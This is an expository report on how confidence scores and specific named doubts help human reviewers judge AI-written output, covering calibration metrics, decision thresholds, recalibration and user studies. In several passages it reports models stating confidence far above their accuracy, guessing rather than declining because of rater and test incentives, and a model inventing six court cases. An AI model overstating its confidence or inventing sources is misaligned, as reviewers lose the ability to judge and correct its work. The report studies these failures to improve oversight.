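# Specific Stated Doubts versus Confidence Scores in AI-Assisted Human Decisions

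## What a single score and a list of doubts each tell a reviewer

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write reports, program code and answers to medical questions. Much of this work is right, but the wrong parts usually read just as smoothly. The reviewer is the person who has to decide what to do with an output before anyone acts on it.

Two kinds of warning can help a reviewer decide. An overall confidence score is one number or label, such as "93%" or "high", for how likely the whole output is to be right. A named doubt identifies a particular claim as uncertain or unchecked, such as "I am not sure of the contract date". A claim is a statement within the output that can be true or false by itself. An "I'm not sure" at the top of the page is a hedge, a verbal sign of uncertainty. It works like a rough overall score because it doesn't identify which claim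 is uncertain.

Most of what researchers know about such warnings comes from AI systems that classify cases, where it is natural to show one probability per case. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) point out that a language model's answer, by contrast, often contains several facts and reasoning steps with different levels of uncertainty.

### Three choices and one memo

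A reviewer can accept an output, reject it or check it, and checking takes time. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page brief. The brief contains figures from three companies' filings and would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and accepts it after six minutes with both errors still in it. Lijo treats the 28-minute difference as borrowed time, which somebody has to make up when the errors come to light.

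Few reviewers can check everything, so they need to know which checks to make. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates readers of online answers who accept, verify or discard each answer depending on their trust in the source, the stakes of the subject and the limited effort they have available. If they would verify an answer but have too little effort available, they let it through unchecked. The simulated readers verified 34.5% of answers with the effort limit and 70.2% without it. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not measure how real people behave.

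Suppose an AI system writes a memo making ten claims about a company that the reviewer's firm may buy. Eight are figures such as revenue and headcount, each 99% likely to be true. The other two are the date on which the company's main supply contract ends and a statement that the company has settled a lawsuit, each only 70% likely to be true. The reviewer might receive the memo with an overall score of 93%, or with a note that the contract date and the lawsuit are uncertain.

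### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To compute it, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, set out, researchers sort N answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers n(b):

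ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |accuracy(b) − mean confidence(b)|, summed over all groups b.

Zero is perfect. For discrimination the common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher score; AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The calculation can go pair by pair, as in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), and if ties count as half a win it comes to:

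AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of right answers × number of wrong answers).

The table applies both measures to twenty invented answers, fourteen right and six wrong, with a separate group for each confidence value.

| Confidence given | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% to every answer | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% to the fourteen right answers, 95% to the six wrong ones | 0.29 | 1.00 |
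| 90% to ten answers, nine of them right; 50% to the other ten, five of them right | 0 | 0.74 |

Wang and colleagues warn about the case in the first row. A constant score equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but gives the reviewer no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the third row, every right answer outranks every wrong one, but the scores on the wrong answers are far too high. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a milder form of this in several openly available models, whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well despite a high ECE. The third row is easier to repair, because a developer with a record of past answers can learn that this model's answers at 95% tend to be wrong and relabel that score. Relabelling doesn't help with a constant score, since right and wrong answers would still share the same label.

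ECE also depends slightly on how the researcher groups the scores. With 95% and 99% in the same group, the third row's ECE falls from 0.292 to 0.278. Grouping doesn't affect AUROC, which uses only the order of the scores, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for comparing signals on different scales. To accept or reject a single answer, a reviewer needs a score that matches the answer's chance of being correct, so ECE matters more. AUROC is more useful for choosing which of many claims to check first, since that requires only a good ranking.

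### Overreliance, underreliance and the usual experiment

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. Both are behaviors, while trust is an attitude. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust because people also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time.

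Researchers usually study reliance on AI with a design that psychologists first used for advice between people. A participant, the "judge", receives advice from an "advisor", here an AI system, and makes the final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such studies. In 20 of them, participants first decided by themselves, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, so applying the results to professional reviewers requires some caution.

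Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, followed this pattern. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a suggestion with high, medium or low confidence and could keep or change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions instead of using a real AI system, and made 10 of the 20 correct. This was still better than people in a pilot study, who got about 26% right unaided. An advisor that is wrong half the time is unusual outside the laboratory, but it gives participants many chances to accept wrong advice, which researchers need in order to observe overreliance.

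The participant's first answer matters when counting cases of reliance. If a participant picks B, the AI also suggests B, and B is wrong, the broad definition counts keeping B as overreliance, even though the advice may have had no influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only where the first answer and the advice differ. Two measures then describe a participant's behaviour: how often they switch from a wrong first answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct first answer despite wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis list these as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and about half of the studies they reviewed use them.

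This design often lets participants only keep or switch their answers, so it leaves out the checking that a reviewer with a memo can do. Villavicencio and colleagues allowed checking. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model's fixed answers, four of which were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open the links in an answer or search the web, and the researchers logged their clicks and searches.

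A single accept-or-reject measure also misses most of what happens with a long text, because people may accept one part and question another, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. The same behaviour can look careless or nearly faultless depending on whether we count memos or claims. If a reviewer accepts a whole memo and one of its ten claims is wrong, a count by memo records one case of overreliance, while a count by claim records nine correct acceptances and one case of overreliance.

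### When one score is enough

Some outputs have no parts that a reviewer could treat separately: a yes or a no, or a single figure to use as it stands. Let p be the probability that such an answer is right, G the gain from accepting a right answer and L the loss from accepting a wrong one, and let rejection be worth zero. On average, accepting is worth pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when

p > L / (G + L).

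If a reviewer gains 10 by accepting a right answer and loses 90 by accepting a wrong one, the threshold for accepting is 90%. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 50%.

Medicine has had this rule for about fifty years. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the probability of disease above which a treatment does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their result as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same expression with G in place of B and L in place of H. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting the rule into the tests developers give models. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a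 penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, and setting G to 1 and L to 9 in the rule gives the same 90%.

Gains and losses are often hard to put into numbers. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, avoid this problem by starting from the probability and asking how large the loss would have to be relative to the gain to change the decision. For a reviewer, this means an answer is worth accepting as long as L/G is smaller than p/(1 − p). At 93%, it is worth accepting unless the loss from a mistake would be more than about 13 times the gain from a right answer. A reviewer can often judge whether it would be without putting a number on either.

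If the reviewer can also check the answer, there are two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a check always shows whether the answer is right and reduces the payoff by C. The reviewer then accepts only right answers, so checking is worth pG − C. Checking is better than rejecting when p is above C/G, and better than accepting when p is below 1 − C/L. With the earlier stakes and C = 3, the reviewer should reject when p is below 30%, check when it is between 30% and about 97%, and accept when it is higher.

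Test errors narrow the range of probabilities where testing makes sense, but the range can still be very wide. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from a study that asked clinicians about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient with no test available, the clinicians' choices implied treatment when the probability of tuberculosis was above 79.6%. With a rapid molecular test available, testing made sense at any probability from 8.2% to 97%.

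None of these rules needs a very precise score. Under Chow's rule (1970), a similar three-zone rule in machine learning, a classifier gives no answer when the probability is too close to the middle. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a cut-off of 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. So for an answer without parts, a label of "accept", "check" or "reject" would work as well as a percentage, if it were based on the reviewer's own stakes and on well-calibrated probabilities, which current models often don't provide.

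Estimating the error rate p reliably can take a lot of work. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer should stop checking only when p is below κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error, c is the time lost later if an error slips through, and R is the time it takes to repair an error caught in time. If κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 minutes and R is 10 minutes, the limit is about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a model stays under that limit on one kind of task, somebody would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them.

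### The memo worked through

With ten claims, it is no longer obvious what a single score should refer to, because at least three different figures describe the memo correctly. The average of the ten probabilities is (8 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.70) / 10 = 0.932, or 93%. The chance that all ten claims are true is 0.99⁸ × 0.70² = 0.452, or 45%, if the errors are independent. The expected number of errors is 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.68.

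A reviewer who mistakes 93% for the chance that the memo is error-free will accept it even if an error would do ten times as much harm as a clean memo does good. The true chance is 45%, so accepting the memo is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is somewhat smaller than the benefit of a clean memo. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* counts a long answer with one or more falsehoods as a single error, which would make 45% the proper score, though the paper adds that considering the number of errors would be natural.

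The 45% also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, perhaps because the model misread one document, the chance of an error-free memo can be as high as 70%. If no two errors ever occur together, it drops to 32%. The expected number of errors is 0.68 in every case, so it is the safer basis for comparing ways of checking.

Suppose the reviewer has time to check two claims and, for now, that a check always finds an error if there is one. A reviewer with only the overall score has no reason to check one claim over another, and two claims picked at random contain 2 × 0.068 = 0.136 errors on average. If the model has named the contract date and the lawsuit as doubtful, checking those two catches 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 errors on average, more than four times as many. After the reviewer corrects any errors found, the chance that the whole memo is true is 92% with the directed checks and about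 54% with the random ones.

Both assumptions are somewhat generous. Zerhoudi's simulated reader judges a verified answer correctly only 80% of the time, and if checks here also found four errors in five, the totals would fall to 0.48 and 0.109, with the ratio unchanged. The assumption that the reviewer chooses claims at random matters more. A reviewer who knows the business may well suspect a lawsuit before a revenue figure, and an expert who would have picked the same two claims anyway gains nothing from having them named. The full difference of 0.464 errors applies to a reviewer who has no idea which claims to suspect.

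Specific doubts can also save the reviewer time. Lijo's model gives the number of minutes worth spending on a draft as κ times the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the 0.85% limit. The model was written for whole drafts, but it also works for single claims if the reviewer has to search each one separately. With the figures given above, it gives about 18 minutes for each of the two doubtful claims and about 50 seconds for each of the other eight, or 42 minutes in all. A reviewer who knows only the average error rate of 6.8% would spend a little over 10 minutes on every claim, or 104 minutes in all. Both reviewers let through the same expected number of errors, about 0.085, but the one who knows which claims are doubtful finishes about an hour earlier.

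How much of this a reviewer gets in practice depends on how well the model targets its doubts at the claims that are in fact wrong. In the memo, the two named claims account for 0.60 of the 0.68 expected errors, or 88%. Seven in ten of these warnings will still send the reviewer to a claim that was right, but that doesn't make the warnings defective. If the model had instead named two of the eight solid claims, checking them would catch only 0.02 expected errors, fewer than checking two claims at random.

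An overall score is useful in some ways that a list of doubts is not. "Unsure of the contract date" doesn't show whether the claim is 70% or 95% likely to be true, and a reviewer needs a number to compare with the acceptance threshold. A score also helps a reviewer with a pile of memos decide which to open first. It can't rank the claims within one memo, because all ten share the same score, so its AUROC across them is 0.5. Separate confidences for each claim would have an AUROC of 0.87, calculated over many memos like this one. A reviewer who has named doubts but no time to check anything can strike out the two doubtful claims and accept the other eight, which have a 92% probability of all being true.

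### When naming adds nothing

All of this depends on the ten claims differing in how likely they are to be true. If every claim in a second memo were 93.2% likely to be true, average confidence would again be 93% and the expected number of errors would again be 0.68. The chance that all ten were true would be 49%, almost the same as before. But checking two claims would catch 0.136 errors on average, whichever two the reviewer picked. A list of doubts would have to include either all ten claims, which wouldn't help the reviewer choose what to check, or a few chosen arbitrarily.

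In general, a reviewer who can make k checks gains from k named doubts

k × (average error probability of the named claims − average error probability of all claims).

For the first memo this is 2 × (0.30 − 0.068) = 0.464 errors, and for the second it is zero. Both memos score 93%, so the reviewer can't tell them apart by score. The gain also disappears if the reviewer will check all ten claims anyway. A list of doubts about what the memo contains doesn't protect against what it omits, such as a large pension debt.

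Some errors also do more harm than others, but the formula counts them all alike. A wrong headcount may do no harm, while a wrong revenue figure could ruin the purchase. Suppose the revenue claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the contract date has a 30% chance. If an error in revenue would do fifty times as much harm, the revenue claim is the better one to check, because 0.01 × 50 is more than 0.30 × 1. The reviewer should go by the probability of an error multiplied by its harm, and a statement of doubt gives only the probability. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, counts only the time lost. As a future extension, it suggests mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

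### Unsure and unchecked

A specific doubt may be about knowledge ("I am unsure of this") or about actions ("I did not check this"). A claim is unchecked if the model did not compare it with any source, file or test, however high the model's confidence.

A model can be confident about a claim it hasn't checked, or doubtful about one it has. It may have produced the memo's revenue figure from its training, with 99% confidence, without ever opening the company's accounts. It may also have looked up the lawsuit in two newspapers and still be unsure because they contradict each other. The reviewer's next step is different in each case. The reviewer can check the revenue figure in a minute by opening the accounts. For the lawsuit, reading the same two newspapers again would achieve little, but a call to the company's lawyers might settle the question.

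How much "I did not check this" changes a reviewer's estimate depends on what the reviewer would otherwise have assumed. Suppose that 90% of the figures a model gives from memory are right, and that comparing figures with their sources catches four out of five wrong ones and never flags a right one. A figure that passes is then right with probability 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02), or 98%. A reviewer who wrongly assumes the model made the comparison will estimate a 2% chance of error when the real chance is 10%. A perfectly calibrated score would already be 90%, which would correct this mistake, but it would not show that a quick and informative check remained to be done.

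Ibrahim and colleagues mention a 2023 incident in which lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The statement "Nobody has looked up these six cases" would have been true and useful at any level of confidence, and anyone with access to a legal database could have acted on it.

A confidence score and a stated doubt also need different tests. If the model gives a 70% chance that the company settled and the company never did, the 70% may still have been a good estimate. Only a long series of such estimates can show whether they are well calibrated. A stated doubt such as "I did not check the contract date" can be checked on its own, usually from a record of the files the model opened. Most reviewers never see that record, so they depend on the model's own account of what it did.

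## Where confidence scores come from and how they fail

Developers have to estimate a confidence score like the memo's 93%, because a language model has no built-in measure of whether its answers are true. They look up the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, ask the model to state a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

### Token probabilities

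A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product

P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n),

where each factor depends on the text before it. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so they cost almost nothing extra.

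Token probabilities measure how likely a wording is, which is only loosely related to whether it is true. Even a model that is certain the contract ends on 31 March may split its probability between "31 March" and "March 31", so that each scores about 50%. High probabilities on wrong answers are more dangerous for a reviewer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied a puzzle game in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). In the game, the probabilities behind the model's moves averaged 97%, but only 53% of the moves were right.

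In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tried to get around the wording problem by showing a model its own answer, asking whether it was true, and reading off the probability of the token "True". According to *Not One Belief* (2026), this probability was fairly well calibrated for large models on many single questions. The method needs a second, short request.

Both versions require token probabilities, which the leading companies mostly withhold. Anthropic's developer interface does not provide them, and OpenAI's switches them off for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Confidence Comes from Experience* that most frontier interfaces don't offer them. Developers who run an open-weight model such as Qwen3.5-397B on local machines don't face this restriction.

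### A number on request

Asking a model for its confidence takes a few extra tokens and works with any model that can follow an instruction, so it is the usual method for commercial systems. The wording of the request matters somewhat. Burleigh has the model give its judgment and reasons before the probability that the judgment is correct, so that the number refers to a fixed answer.

Early results were poor. Burleigh cites AUROC values of 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But in 2023 Tian and colleagues found that for models trained on human preferences, a stated confidence score could be better calibrated than their raw token probabilities.

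It is less clear what a stated confidence score measures. Zhang and colleagues summarize studies of the computations inside models, which suggest that the score is more than a copy of the token probabilities. It seems to track how committed the model is to its answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. It can also change for irrelevant reasons. In the dialogues that *Not One Belief* analyzes, the stated confidence of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed mainly with the number of turns in the conversation and hardly with the evidence.

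### Agreement across repeated samples

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a developer asks a model ten times when the supply contract ends. Three answers read "31 March 2027", two "March 31, 2027", two "the last day of March 2027", two "30 June 2027" and one "31 December 2027". The most common answer has a share of 30% if the developer counts by exact wording, but 70% if they count by meaning.

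Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues developed, builds on the count by meaning. The developer groups the samples, usually with a second model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ p(m) × ln p(m), summed over all meanings m,

where p(m) is the share of samples with meaning m. H is zero if all ten samples agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. For the contract date it is 0.80. If the developer treated every wording as a separate answer, it would be 1.56, and the model would look much less sure of the date than it is. Entropy is not itself a probability, so it can rank answers but needs a further conversion before a reviewer can compare it with a threshold.

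Any commercial model can be sampled repeatedly, but each request costs money. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer finance questions from a folder of mostly irrelevant documents. Each answer from GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 29 cents, so ten samples would cost nearly three dollars. Zhang and colleagues consider ten repetitions impractical for AI agents that work through long tasks. They did compare the methods on programming tasks, but whole programs seldom matched, so they had to score agreement by the overlap in short runs of text.

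Agreement also fails to detect errors the model makes consistently. If the model misreads the contract the same way every time, all ten samples will give the same wrong date, and the score will be 100%.

### What recalibration can repair

A developer who has a few hundred past answers with known outcomes can correct a score that is too high or too low on average. The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017. It divides every logit by one number T before converting the logits into probabilities:

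p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summed over all options j,

where z(i) is the logit of option i. With T = 1 nothing changes. A larger T pulls the probabilities towards each other, and a smaller one pushes them apart. The developer chooses the T that fits the past answers best and then applies it to new ones.

When only a stated percentage is available, the developer can divide its log-odds by T instead. With T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds, so 99 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1. Scores of 99%, 95% and 90% become 91%, 81% and 75%.

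If those three scores were too high, the new ones may be about right, and ECE falls. But AUROC stays the same, because the order of the three has not changed. A wrong answer at 95% that outranked a right one at 90% still outranks it at 81% against 75%. (With more than two options the order of answers to different questions can shift slightly, though nothing in the procedure aims to move the right ones up.)

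*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on two question sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, temperature scaling cut calibration error (ECE) from 0.386 to 0.154 but left AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, at 0.794. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, ECE was only 0.046 before scaling, but AUROC was 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and it was 0.505 after scaling. A reviewer could trust the average of the TriviaQA scores but could hardly use them to decide which answers to check.

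*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the general form of more flexible corrections as a function, learned from past answers, that converts a raw score into a new one. Such a function can reorder scores, but like the simple relabelling described earlier, it can't separate two answers with the same raw score. Burleigh found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values across 2,100 decisions, so any correction of this kind would leave most of its right and wrong answers tied.

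Separating them requires information from outside the score. Zhang and colleagues keep a record of a model's graded past tasks. For each new task, they retrieve the 50 most similar ones on which the model stated a similar confidence and look up how often it succeeded. They then show the model some of this history, have it state its confidence again, and average the two figures. In 23 of 24 comparisons, this method equalled or beat ten-sample agreement on AUROC while needing only one full answer. It also needs graded outcomes, which a firm that has just started using a model won't have. Records from another model usually worked almost as well, except where the two models tended to fail on different questions.

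### Measurements on recent models

The table gives results for stated confidence from three studies published in the second half of 2026.

| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 0.067 | not reported | ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), *ConfidenceBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | same | 0.069 | not reported | same |
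| Gemini 3.1 Pro | same | 0.086 | not reported | same |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | same | 0.344 | not reported | same |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 0.059 | 0.696 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | same | 0.222 | 0.659 | same |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mathematics | 0.136 | 0.686 | *When Words Fall Short* (2026) |
| GPT-5 mini | same | 0.181 | 0.638 | same |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | same | 0.300 | 0.584 | same |

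The best models are now fairly well calibrated on average. In *ConfidenceBench*, a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.053, not much better than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A quarter of the questions were about facts unavailable to any model, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models usually stated 25% confidence on these, the chance of a correct blind guess among four options, but were right more often than that. This underconfidence is fairly harmless, since it only prompts an unnecessary check.

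The weaker models did much worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Five of their 15 models scored worse than a program would if it picked answers at random and always stated 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, even though it was among the newest.

Discrimination is weaker, with no AUROC value in the table reaching 0.7, but it varies greatly with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.584 on mathematics problems but 0.857 when Burleigh had it mark whether students had explained their mathematics correctly. On the same marking task, GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.757 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.678. The prompts also differed between the two studies, so the task may not account for the whole gap, but a developer can't assume that confidence measurements from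 one kind of work hold for another.

In Sánchez's audit, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% on a quiz about charts and got 97.1% of the answers right. On harder questions about financial documents, its confidence was still about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. A reviewer who had learned to trust the model on charts could not have detected this drop in accuracy from the score. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated than GPT-5.6 Sol on the documents but underconfident on the charts, where its confidence averaged 89.3% and it also got 97.1% right. The document test has only 41 questions, which each model answered three times. Sánchez also found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how strictly the automatic grader judged the answers.

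All of these models predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the exact figures may no longer hold for the newest systems.

### Why training and grading reward confident guesses

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce good calibration. If the probabilities were systematically too high, lowering them would improve the model's predictions, so training pushes them towards the right level. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after this stage and clearly worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

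Part of the later pressure to sound confident comes from human raters. Developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward for the language model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so the reward trains the language model to sound sure.

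Tests add to this pressure because most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so guessing scores better however small the chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. The paper also reports asking DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday, to be stated only if known. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

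Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a benchmarking firm, measures how often models do this. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The rate is therefore the share of guesses among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

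The share of a model's given answers that are wrong is more useful to a reviewer, and the published figures allow a rough estimate if we ignore partly right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed wrongly on 50% of the questions it didn't get right, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 48. These figures imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, so about 21% of its answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy of any model, 79%, and a net score of 67. This implies that it guessed wrongly on somewhat more than half of the questions it didn't get right, but only about 13% of its answers were wrong, because it got more questions right.

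These rates have not fallen steadily. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported 81% for GPT-5. In September 2026, before the firm revised the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. This showed that a developer could cut guessing nearly in half without losing accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. The rate also does not account for any confidence the model states. A model that answered every question but marked its guesses as 10% likely would have the worst possible rate, even though a reviewer could use its answers safely.

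Test makers have begun to change the incentive to guess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on these questions now makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and avoiding guesses makes up another 5%. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, one more guess would raise the index only if it had more than about a 58% chance of being right, whereas under ordinary grading any chance above zero is enough.

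### Scores for long answers

A memo with nine true claims and one false one is neither right nor wrong as a whole, unlike the answers considered so far. Someone has to decide what counts as success for such a memo before anyone can give it a confidence score or test the score's calibration.

A confidence score can vary greatly depending on what counts as correct. GDP.pdf tests models on professional questions about long documents. Graders compare the answers with 1,275 criteria across 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks, the best result that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. If failures were independent and equally likely for every criterion, a model would need to meet about 92% of the criteria to pass a third of the tasks. Scores of 92% and 33% would then both be perfectly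 calibrated for the same answers, the first for the share of criteria met and the second for the chance of meeting them all.

A confidence score for a long memo can come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or asking the model, but none of these methods makes clear what the score measures. The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer, whatever the content, so 500 tokens at 99% each give a score of 0.7%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 99%, but a single wrong date would barely change that average. Ten samples of a long memo will almost never match in full, even if they agree on every important fact. Asking the model for "the probability that your answer is correct" doesn't define "correct", so the model may interpret it differently from one memo to the next.

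Recalibration depends on the same choice. A well-fitted score for the memo in the previous section would be near 45% if the developer fits the correction to past memos graded as wholes, and near 93% if the developer grades them claim by claim. The label should therefore state what the percentage refers to, for example "45% chance that all ten claims are true" or "about 93% of the claims are likely to be true".

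## What people do when shown a confidence score

A precise label helps only if people read it as the developer intended. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular chatbot users about designs that put a percentage or a "high" or "low" label under an answer. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so the user didn't have to. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

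The most dangerous reading for a reviewer is that the score means the answer was double-checked, because the reviewer then has no reason to check confident but unchecked claims, such as the memo's revenue figure. The eight interviews, with people aged 16 to 29, show that all of these readings occur but can't show how common each one is.

Professionals misread uncertainty too. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested a planning tool with nurses and shift planners (*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 2026). The tool drew a band around each forecast of staffing needs to show where the true figure should fall 95% of the time. Participants often misinterpreted the band, and it made them less confident in their decisions. Some loss of confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not when it comes from a misunderstanding.

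Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident, compared with 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they verified an answer, and they more often searched online or looked at the sources it gave. This fits the interviews, where people described a score mainly as a cue for further research and wanted sources alongside it.

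### Small effects on first impressions

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people each studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the conditions used right answers and half used wrong ones. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. High and low confidence appeared on both right and wrong answers, so participants could not use the indicator to tell whether an answer was right.

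On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. A high-confidence label therefore raised ratings about as much as being right did, and both effects were small. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect differed between right and wrong answers. The format also made little difference. Plain labels earned slightly more initial trust than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

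The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust no longer differed between the types of indicator, but participants now trusted right answers almost two standard deviations more than wrong ones. The indicators' loss of influence is unsurprising, since an estimate of whether an answer is right has no further use once the truth is known. The change in trust is more relevant to a reviewer who will use the same system again. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, and it fell most after confident errors. Part of this may be because people trusted confident answers more to begin with.

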